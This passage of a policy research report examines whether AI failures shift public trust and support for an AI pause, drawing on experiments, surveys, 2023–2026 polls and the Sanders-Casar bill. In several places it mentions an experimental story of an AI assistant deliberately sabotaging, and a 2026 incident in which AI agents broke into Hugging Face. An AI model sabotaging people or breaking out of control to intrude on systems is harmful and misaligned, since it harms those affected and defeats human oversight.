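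The first experiment, with 720 people, found no clear double standard. The sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and that of human personal assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these two increases could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15.

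When Ezal was described as an AI, its own rating rose by 2.79 points. The rating of AIs that had done nothing rose about two-fifths as much, which is a large spillover from one short story. However, the term "double standard" can mislead, because even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely to behave immorally than humans. AI's reputation fell more than humanity's, but from a higher starting point.

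Manoli and colleagues used a scenario that resembles a control failure more than an everyday error, so their result is more relevant to a pause than a result about bad forecasts. Unlike a real incident, however, their story states that the AI meant to do harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, people argued about whether an agent can want anything at all, and spillover may be weaker when the facts leave room for that argument. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so the experiments cannot show whether the suspicion lasts.

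It is also unclear whether people blame the AI in the first place. Manoli and colleagues describe a study in which 248 people read about car accidents and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially for severe accidents. In another, 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk, and when harm followed they blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation. The second study's proposed explanation is that people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, people could blame an AI's failure on the company that built it, which would favour lawsuits over a pause.

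### Trust, perceived risk and support for restrictions

The best source here for a link between trust and policy is a survey of 1,099 American adults, recruited to match the census, who answered between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses their answers. Respondents said how much they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots, game-playing AI, AI companies and the government. They also said whether they thought AI would harm them, other Americans or future generations, or cause human extinction.

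The researchers combined the policy questions into two scores. One measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation. The other measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Neither score exactly measures support for a pause. A ban on smarter-than-human AI is closer to a pause in what it would stop, but the questions did not say the ban would be temporary. Someone might also oppose sentient AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

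The table gives the main results. Each figure is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a trust or risk score that is one standard deviation higher. The figures are adjusted for the other scores in the same column and for characteristics such as age, sex and politics.

| | Slowing: trust scores only | Slowing: with perceived risk | Banning: trust scores only | Banning: with perceived risk |
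|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |

People who trust AI less tend to support restrictions more. Controlling for perceived risk shrinks this association by half or more, and perceived risk is clearly the stronger predictor. Most likely, the association exists largely because distrustful people also see more danger. If so, a failure that makes AI look unreliable but harmless would do little to raise support for a pause.

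In this survey, people who distrusted AI also tended to distrust the government, and people who distrusted the government tended to support restrictions less. If a failure made people doubt both the AI industry and the officials who were supposed to supervise it, the first doubt could raise support for restrictions while the second lowered it.

None of this shows that a loss of trust causes support for restrictions, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes with these data. Someone who already wants a ban, perhaps because of jobs or religion, may describe AI as risky for that reason. The question format could also inflate the link between perceived risk and support for bans. People rated their agreement with statements about each, and agreeing meant more worry or more support, so anyone inclined to agree with everything would score high on both. That habit cannot explain the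 negative link between trust in AI and support for bans, because agreeing with the trust statements meant more trust.

If we generously assume that the link between trust and policy views is causal, we can combine the studies to estimate roughly how large the effect would be. Confidence fell by 0.7 standard deviations in the first forecasting study. If two-fifths of that drop spills over to AI in general, as in the story about Ezal, trust in AI falls by 0.28 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.37 gives a rise of about 0.10 standard deviations in support for slowing AI, or 0.16 points on the survey's seven-point scale. The exact figure is meaningless because the studies' measures weren't designed to be combined. But the calculation suggests that even a marked loss of trust in one system might shift policy views only slightly, unless the failure also made AI seem more dangerous.

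### Which messages people find compelling

Stories about harm to a user may do more to motivate political action than warnings of catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.

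Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two young people whose deaths news reports had linked to chatbots. The researchers also report that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about AI and suicide became prominent in late August 2025.

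Random selection of the messages makes the comparison fair, and the method shows how far apart they are as well as their order. But it measures them only against each other. Each choice sets one message against three others, so the top message could still leave most people unmoved, and the bottom one could persuade many people who found something else more urgent. One weak message can also pull down a theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist, and existential risk likewise had only three messages.

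The test did not include a question about a pause. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, hope that concern about jobs and children will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against larger risks. That could happen, but parents alarmed by chatbots might also demand age limits, get them, and lose interest. The researchers' focus groups give a reason for doubt, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

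The fieldwork also came nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, when catastrophe was still an abstract danger to most people. The American focus groups of August 2026 suggest that a real control failure may persuade people when a message about extinction cannot. Repeating the October 2025 test with a message about the break-in would be a cheap way to check this.

### From "I would not use this" to "nobody should build it"

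For an AI error to raise support for a pause, people have to go from judging a product to judging an industry. Someone who stops using a chatbot because it invents facts may just want a better one, which is an argument for building stronger models. To support a pause, people must conclude that this kind of fault gets worse, or at least more dangerous, as models improve.

Some people may doubt that the next AI model will fix the last one's errors, because they believe AI doesn't learn from mistakes. In the 2015 forecasting studies, participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But they were judging a fixed statistical formula, and they were largely right about it. Their belief may not apply to AI, because companies constantly release new models and advertise each one as an improvement.

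People can also refuse to use a product, such as a motorcycle, without wanting to stop others from making it. In the forecasting experiments, participants decided only where to stake their own bonus. Manoli and colleagues asked for moral ratings, which are closer to political views, but a person can think badly of AIs and still prefer to let the market or the courts deal with them.

In the 2023 survey, trust in AI and support for slowing it had a correlation of −0.46, so differences in trust account for about 21% (the square of the correlation) of the differences in support. Many people must therefore distrust AI without much wanting to slow it, or trust it and want to slow it anyway. Perceived risk predicts support better, with a correlation of 0.60 that accounts for 36% of the differences, though neither predicts it very well.

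### An experiment that would test the claim

None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to read about an AI failure and then asked whether they supported a pause. The August 2026 focus groups were closest in subject but did not use random assignment. A randomized experiment on how AI failures affect support for a pause would not be difficult to run, and its design could borrow from existing studies.

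Participants would read one of five short news reports. Three would describe real AI failures: an everyday error, a case of harm to a user, and a control failure. A fourth would describe human criminals breaking into a company and doing the same damage as the AI agents, and the fifth would cover a neutral topic. The report about human criminals is included because any alarming story might make people want more rules, which a comparison with neutral news alone could not rule out.

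Afterwards, all participants would answer the same questions. The main question would specify the policy, for example a legally required halt of at least six months to training any model more powerful than the best available today. Separate questions would cover a slowdown, stricter liability and compulsory incident reporting, because people may support all of these measures, in which case high support for a pause would mean less. Participants would also say whether they would use the system in the report or a competitor's, and how dangerous they expected future models to be. These answers would show directly how many people who reject a product also want to stop its successors.

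The researchers could separate distrust from fear by writing two versions of the control failure with the same facts, one stressing the agent's poor judgement and the other its skill in breaking in. If only the second version raised support for a pause, doubts about the agent's competence would not explain the increase.

The sample would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, at the usual 95% confidence, each group needs about

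$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $p$ is the share who support a pause. With $p = 0.5$ and a difference of 5 percentage points, that is 1,568 per group, or 7,840 for the five reports. Detecting 2.5 points would take four times as many. Researchers should also question everyone again about six weeks later, and if 30% dropped out by then, they would need to start with 2,240 per group to keep the same precision. A second version of the control failure would add another group.

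Even a well-run experiment could underestimate the effect of the original news if participants already know about the break-ins, because reading about one again may not change their answers. Researchers could ask about prior knowledge before showing anyone a report, then separately analyze the answers of those who hadn't heard of the break-ins. Judging by the focus groups, that group may be large.

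## How many people support a pause, and how firmly

Polls from September 2026 put American support for stopping or pausing AI development between 12% and 68%. Most of that range comes from differences in how the polls asked the question. When a poll offers a slowdown as well as a stop, most people who want restraint choose the slowdown. When the only choice is between pausing and carrying on, about half choose the pause. Far fewer seem to care enough about AI for it to decide their vote.

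### Polls from 2023 to 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the exact wording of five American polls from 2026. Two of them, one by CBS News and YouGov and the other by Quinnipiac University, offered "stop" as an answer. Public First ran a third September poll for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and a Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives the results. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported on a poll of likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

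Some polls come from groups that want stricter rules on AI. The AI Policy Institute polled voters in July 2023 and published another poll, *The AI Safety Majority*, in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, published a survey in 2025. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on AI risk among other causes, asked about a pause in April 2023.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Choice offered | Result |
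|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 US adults | Stop or slow down powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster, 4% no answer |
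| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| Data for Progress (progressive pollster) | Released 9 September 2026; over 1,300 US likely voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
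| AI Policy Institute (advocacy) | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 US likely voters | Agree or disagree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control over it | 82% agree |
| Future of Life Institute (advocacy) | 2025; US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy) | July 2023; about 1,000 US voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
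| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |

An advocacy group can choose questions that suit its case and publish only the answers it likes, so its polls warrant more caution. But sponsorship does not explain all of the support, since Quinnipiac has no campaign to promote and 77% of its respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down.

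### Why "stop" got 12% in one poll and 30% in another

Quinnipiac began its interviews six days after CBS finished. In that time the share choosing "stop" went from 12% to 30%, and the share choosing either "stop" or "slow down" went from 55% to 77%. The two polls have margins of error of 2.5 and 3.5 points, which gives a margin on the difference of about

$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.3$$

points. Sampling error cannot account for a gap of 18 points, let alone 22.

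The most likely cause is the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes the stop temporary and specifies what would end it. CBS offered only "stop development", which people could easily take to mean permanently. A permanent stop would mean giving up AI's possible benefits, and according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. The CBS article concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. This is a fair summary of the answers, but it doesn't show that Americans reject a pause, because the question didn't offer a temporary stop.

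Quinnipiac's phrase also makes the other answers less attractive. Choosing "the current pace" meant passing over two options that mentioned safety, which may have felt careless. In that poll 14% chose it, compared with 37% in the CBS poll. The two questions also differed in scope. "Powerful AI systems" sounds like the few models that worry experts, whereas "A.I. research and development" could include hospital software for reading X-rays.

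Some opinions may have changed between the polls. Sanders introduced his bill on 23 September, and news of OpenAI's second training pause came out while Quinnipiac was interviewing. But a shift of 22 points in about a week would be extraordinary. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, with no option to slow down. Digi24's Romanian report, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, describes the first option as saying that AI is good enough now and a pause would reduce the risks, and the second as saying that development should continue for further benefits. Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

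Some of those people would presumably have chosen a slowdown if they could. In the United States, between 45% and 51% supported a pause. If Quinnipiac is right that 30% want a stop even when they can choose a slowdown, the other 15 to 21 points must come mainly from the 47% who prefer a slowdown, which means a third to just under half of them. If CBS's 12% is right, the other 33 to 39 points must come mainly from the 43% who prefer a slowdown, which means at least three-quarters of them. This calculation is very rough because it treats three different questions as if they measured the same thing. It does suggest that many people who ask for a slowdown would accept a pause as second best, though how many is unknown.

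News reports can make this even less clear. Digi24 wrote that a majority wanted to suspend development, whereas topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek report on the same poll, called the group a plurality, the largest group but not necessarily more than half. The Greek report is right, since even in Britain the figure was at most 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

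Agree-or-disagree questions are at the other extreme. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute put three statements about control to voters. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% agreed with the second statement, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The last proposal would halt some of the most ambitious work in the industry, yet it drew almost as much agreement as an off switch. The likelier explanation is that many people will agree with any sensible-sounding statement about safety when nobody mentions its drawbacks, though voters may really be that united.

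Several pollsters asked only about pace. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January, 64% in an AP-NORC poll in late September and 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in early October. People who say this may want anything from a moratorium to a little more caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pause on training frontier models might do little to prevent that.

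### How high support was before 2026

Majorities wanted slower development long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, people who wanted to slow AI down outnumbered those who wanted to speed it up by nine to one. Fewer people supported a pause, but they already outnumbered opponents. Rethink Priorities found 51% support in April 2023, while YouGov had found 58 to 61% with various wordings. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure.

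The same preference turned up in 2025, when 77% of respondents to the Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). A year later, 77% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll chose "stop" or "slow down". The two questions have little in common, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same between the polls. Quinnipiac's 77% shouldn't be attributed to the summer's break-ins either.

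The Future of Life Institute survey also shows how loosely people hold these positions. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. Since the two shares total well over 100%, at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Those answers are consistent if respondents meant a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some probably just wanted more caution and agreed to both.

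A high starting level makes the effect of a failure harder to detect. Suppose a failure persuades a fraction $c$ of the people who do not yet favour a measure. If a share $s$ favoured it before, support rises by

$$c\,(1 - s)$$

With an invented $c$ of one in ten, support for a stop would rise by 7 points from Quinnipiac's 30%, while support for stopping or slowing down would rise by only 2.3 points from 77%. A pollster would need about 350 people in each of two polls to tell the first rise from chance, and about 2,500 in each for the second. The real gap between the two rises is probably larger, since people who don't want even a slowdown in September 2026 are likely to be hard to persuade.

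For this reason, the share who want a stop is a better measure of the effect of failures than the share who want any kind of restraint. The combined figure also doesn't change when someone moves from "slow down" to "stop", which is the most important shift for the claim about pauses.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The 68% in the Data for Progress poll concerns an actual proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes well beyond a pause. According to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligent system. The summary defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a system that only equalled people at enough tasks, though a voter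 who hears "superintelligence" may picture something far beyond human ability.

The pause would cover less powerful systems. In the House version, it would generally apply to any system trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

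The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but this one has no set length. Its end would depend on how quickly the government hired people and wrote rules, so Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department. According to The Standard, a company also could not modify a covered model during the pause, which might prevent it from fixing a safety flaw.

Respondents to the Data for Progress poll can't have weighed all this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, still described the legislation as "forthcoming" on 3 September. The poll results came out six days later, two weeks before Sanders introduced the Senate bill. Common Dreams reports the percentages without the wording, so it is unclear whether respondents heard about prison terms or who had written the bill. The pollster combined a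 temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone could support the package only for the ban, or like the pause but oppose the package because the ban seemed absurd. The 68% is decent evidence that voters like the general idea, but poor evidence of how many want the pause in particular.

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both were still in committee in early November. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

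Supporters of a pause bill would start in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. But President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, which is unlikely, an override would need dozens of Republican votes.

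### Safety and the race with China

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Many Americans share the concern. Most people in the CBS poll thought the country needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China.

Yet large majorities choose safety over staying ahead when pollsters ask which matters more. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The gap was similar before the break-ins. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay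 ahead of countries like China.

People who put safety first often want to compete as well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before staying in the lead, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to elbalad.news' Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. These add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have said both. A slowdown suits people who hold both views because it promises more safety without giving up on competing. A pause forces them to choose between the two, which may partly explain why fewer people support it.

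None of these questions asked respondents to give up much for safety. The phrase "safely and responsibly" is hard to disagree with, and people may imagine that a careful country can still stay ahead. Public First came closer to posing a trade-off by asking whether it was acceptable for a country to fall behind others if that meant developing AI more responsibly. Pluralities in several of the six countries said it was. But nearly half of Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

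A pollster could learn more by asking about two versions of the same pause, one that only American companies observe and one that China joins. The first would get less support, at least among the conservative men in the August focus groups. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its pause would take effect without them.

### Party differences

In every poll that gives results by party, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want restraint, but the gap varies a great deal. The table lists the polls by date and shows the share who gave the more cautious answer.

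| Poll and answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January: AI use is moving too quickly | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy), June: require an off switch | 88% | 86% | 83% | 5 |
| Data for Progress (progressive pollster), early September: support the Sanders-Casar proposal | 72% | 70% | 63% | 9 |
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September: stop or slow down | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 |
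| AP-NORC, late September: developing too fast | 76% | not separate | 54% | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, early October: advancing too quickly | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 |

The gap between the parties was 5 to 10 points in the first three polls and 22 to 27 points in the last three. Between the two sets of polls, in mid-September, Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump publicly rejected the idea. The wider gap looks like the effect of a party cue, but the later pollsters also asked different questions, and the two early polls with the smallest gaps were by organisations with a political aim.

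The January and October polls are the easiest to compare, since both asked whether AI was moving too quickly. Republican agreement was 54% in January and 59% in October, while Democratic agreement was 64% and then 82%. These figures suggest that the gap widened because Democrats became more worried, not because Republicans followed Trump, though he may have kept Republican concern from rising as much. This is weak evidence, because the polls were run by different pollsters and Fox asked about the "use" of AI while The Economist asked about AI itself.

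Republicans seem more willing to say that AI is moving too fast than to say that anyone should act. Most of them said so in all three polls about pace, but only 41% in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop or slow down. Trump's 2024 voters were similarly divided in Politico's poll, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. This is effectively a tie, because a 4-point lead would be barely outside the margin of error even in the full sample of 2,000, and Trump voters were only part of it. The 63% of Republicans who backed the Sanders-Casar proposal are hard to reconcile with either result, unless the question presented the proposal favourably. Many of them might have answered differently if they had known that it came from Bernie Sanders.

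In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That could help a pause, since people are more likely to change their minds about a policy before they treat it as part of their party's identity. It also means people who want a pause have no obvious party to vote for.

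### People without an opinion

The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that many people have no settled view: 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or did not answer. Among those with an opinion, 81% were in favour (55 out of 68). A campaigner could therefore accurately report overwhelming support, even though a sceptic who counted all respondents would find only a bare majority.

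Other pollsters recorded far fewer undecided people, with 4% at Quinnipiac, 7% at Data for Progress and 1% at Fox News. Quinnipiac's figure was about an eighth of the one Reuters/Ipsos reported a week earlier, and public opinion did not change that much in a week. The share of undecided people depends partly on how easy it is to skip a question, and people with no real opinion will often pick an answer if "unsure" isn't clearly offered. A mild option such as "slow down" is an easy choice for them, so part of the support for a slowdown may come from people who had not thought about it until the pollster asked.

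Lack of information only partly explains this uncertainty. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but the companies' calls still appear to have been more widely known than the Hugging Face break-in was among the August focus groups. Some of September's support may therefore reflect what industry leaders were saying rather than the failures themselves.

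Undecided people matter for the claim because they are probably the easiest to persuade. A failure could move them toward a pause, but a good argument about China could just as easily move them away from it. Pollsters could measure firmness by presenting each respondent with the best objection and then repeating the question.

### AI as a voting issue

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about. Half of those polled said AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The group would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes that result easier to believe.

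AI was still at the bottom of the list nearly two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a very visible control failure, and after METR's review had been in the headlines. The ranking can't show whether the break-in made AI more important to voters, because AI might have been even further behind the other issues before it.

Exit polls from the November midterms seem to show something different. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in NBC's poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

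Voters can name as many major factors as they like, so naming an issue doesn't mean they rank it highly. In the same exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. AI can be a major factor for half the electorate and still rank last on a list of 13, if the other 12 are major factors for even more people.

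Both exit polls also concern data centres, which many voters dislike for local reasons. In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65% opposed having one in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, the researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

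Opposition to data centres changed how people voted. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against them, including a construction ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The Maine measure resembles a pause in form, and some politicians treat opposing data centres and pausing AI as one cause. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. But a company can build its next data centre in another state and train the same model there, so a vote against a noisy building that uses a lot of water doesn't show whether the voter would stop the training if it took place somewhere else.

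## What polls show before and after AI failures

The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly did not rise in the week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By early October it was 8 points higher, but in the meantime AI executives had called for a slowdown, President Trump had rejected one, and the pollster had switched from interviewing all adult citizens to only registered voters. In a separate daily survey, support for AI development has been falling since about April 2025, more than a year before the break-ins.

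### Why two results of 71% are not comparable

A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, conducted on 9–11 May, found that 71% of American adult citizens thought AI was moving too fast. Hendrix reports that in the Economist/YouGov poll of 2–5 October, 71% of registered voters thought it was advancing too quickly. The two figures describe different groups, so the match does not show that the summer's break-ins left opinion unchanged.

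But these were different questions. In May, people could answer only that AI was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. In October, they could also say they didn't know, and this option can make a large difference. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people almost the same question as YouGov's in May, but let them answer "not sure". Of these people, 57% said "too fast" and 15% said "not sure". Among those who gave an opinion, 67% said "too fast", much closer to YouGov's 71%.

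The right baseline is YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, which used the same question and answer options as the October poll (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's poll of 25–27 July also had matching answer options (YouGov, 2026). The party figures for the earlier polls come from YouGov's articles on the results (YouGov, 2026; YouGov, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too quickly | Right pace | Too slowly | Don't know | Democrats: too quickly | Independents: too quickly | Republicans: too quickly |
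|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May (different question) | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% (the remainder) | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% | 21% | 1% | 7% | 82% | 74% | 59% |

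Pew Research Center found a similar level in February, before the break-ins, when 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

The margins of error in the YouGov polls are between 3.3 and 3.5 points. They are wider than the formula for a simple random sample would give, because YouGov weights its respondents to match the population, and weighting makes a sample less precise. With a margin of about 3.4 points on each poll, the margin on the difference between two of them is

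$$3.4 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.8$$

points. A true change of less than 5 points could therefore easily go unseen. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, it would have to be about 7 points.

The July poll began four days after OpenAI's admission. The share answering "too quickly" had fallen from 65% to 63%, and allowing for sampling error, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect on the public as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about people who knew of the break-in, since most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of it.

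From July to October the share rose from 63% to 71%, which sampling error alone is unlikely to explain.

### Registered voters and undecided people

The October sample left out people who were not registered to vote, about 26% of adult citizens in the June poll. If registered voters were already $g$ points more likely than other citizens to say "too quickly", leaving out the others would raise the result by

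$$0.26\,g$$

points without anyone changing their mind. A gap of 15 points would account for about 4 of the 8 points, and the remaining 4 would be within the margin of error. To account for the whole rise, the gap would have to be about 31 points, which is hard to believe.

A smaller gap is quite likely. Young adults are less likely to register, and in May only 64% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those 65 or over. People who are not registered may also follow the news less and more often have no opinion. YouGov asks respondents whether they are registered, so it could settle this by recalculating the June and July results for registered voters alone.

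The rise also came partly from people who would otherwise have been undecided. Between July and October, "don't know" fell by 4 points, "about the right pace" by 3 and "too slowly" by 1. Among people with an opinion, "too quickly" went from 71% to 76%, a rise of between 5 and 6 points, which is barely outside the margin of error. The October figure was only 2 points above June's 74%. Campaigners for a pause might still welcome this, because undecided people who become worried are new supporters. But there is little sign that many people who were content with the pace of AI in June had changed their minds by October.

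### Democrats and Republicans moved differently

Between June and October, the share of people who said AI was advancing too quickly rose by 11 points among Democrats and 15 among independents, but fell by 7 among Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans widened from 5 points to 23.

Republican concern fell by 7 points on the YouGov question, which gives a better comparison than Fox News's January and October polls, where it appeared to have risen slightly. But each party is only about a third of the YouGov sample, so the margin of error on a change within one party is about 8 or 9 points, and the Republican fall could be chance. The gap between the parties widened by 18 points, which is harder to attribute to chance because the margin of error on that change is about 12 points.

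A break-in by AI agents gives Republicans as much reason to worry as Democrats. If news of it were the main cause, worry should have risen in both parties, unless their members heard different accounts. Worry among Republicans instead fell from 66% in June to 56% in July, then rose to 59% in October. Trump did not publicly reject a slowdown until September, so his remarks cannot explain the whole change among Republicans either. The rise among Democrats looks more like a response to the argument over AI in an election campaign, although many of them may have needed both the break-ins and the argument to become worried.

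### A survey of 11 people a day

Unlike two or three separate polls, a daily survey can show whether opinion was already moving before an event. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, set one up partly because he expected incidents to affect opinion at unpredictable times and wanted comparable answers from before, during and after them. The June 2026 version of his paper covers 8,551 people.

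Jones is a sociologist at Stony Brook University who pays for the survey himself. Every day since 18 April 2024, his software has recruited 11 new American adults through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which he codes from −3 to +3.

Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30, which ended on 31 May 2026. Jones found that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. He estimated that date using segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the earlier data and another to the later data, and finds where they meet.

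In June 2025, PR Newswire's *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (2025) reported that public support for AI was rising, based on answers up to April 2025. That was true of the period it covered, but later data show that support began to fall in April, a change that was not visible at the time. If the break-ins of 2026 made support fall faster without causing a sudden drop, that might also take many months to show.

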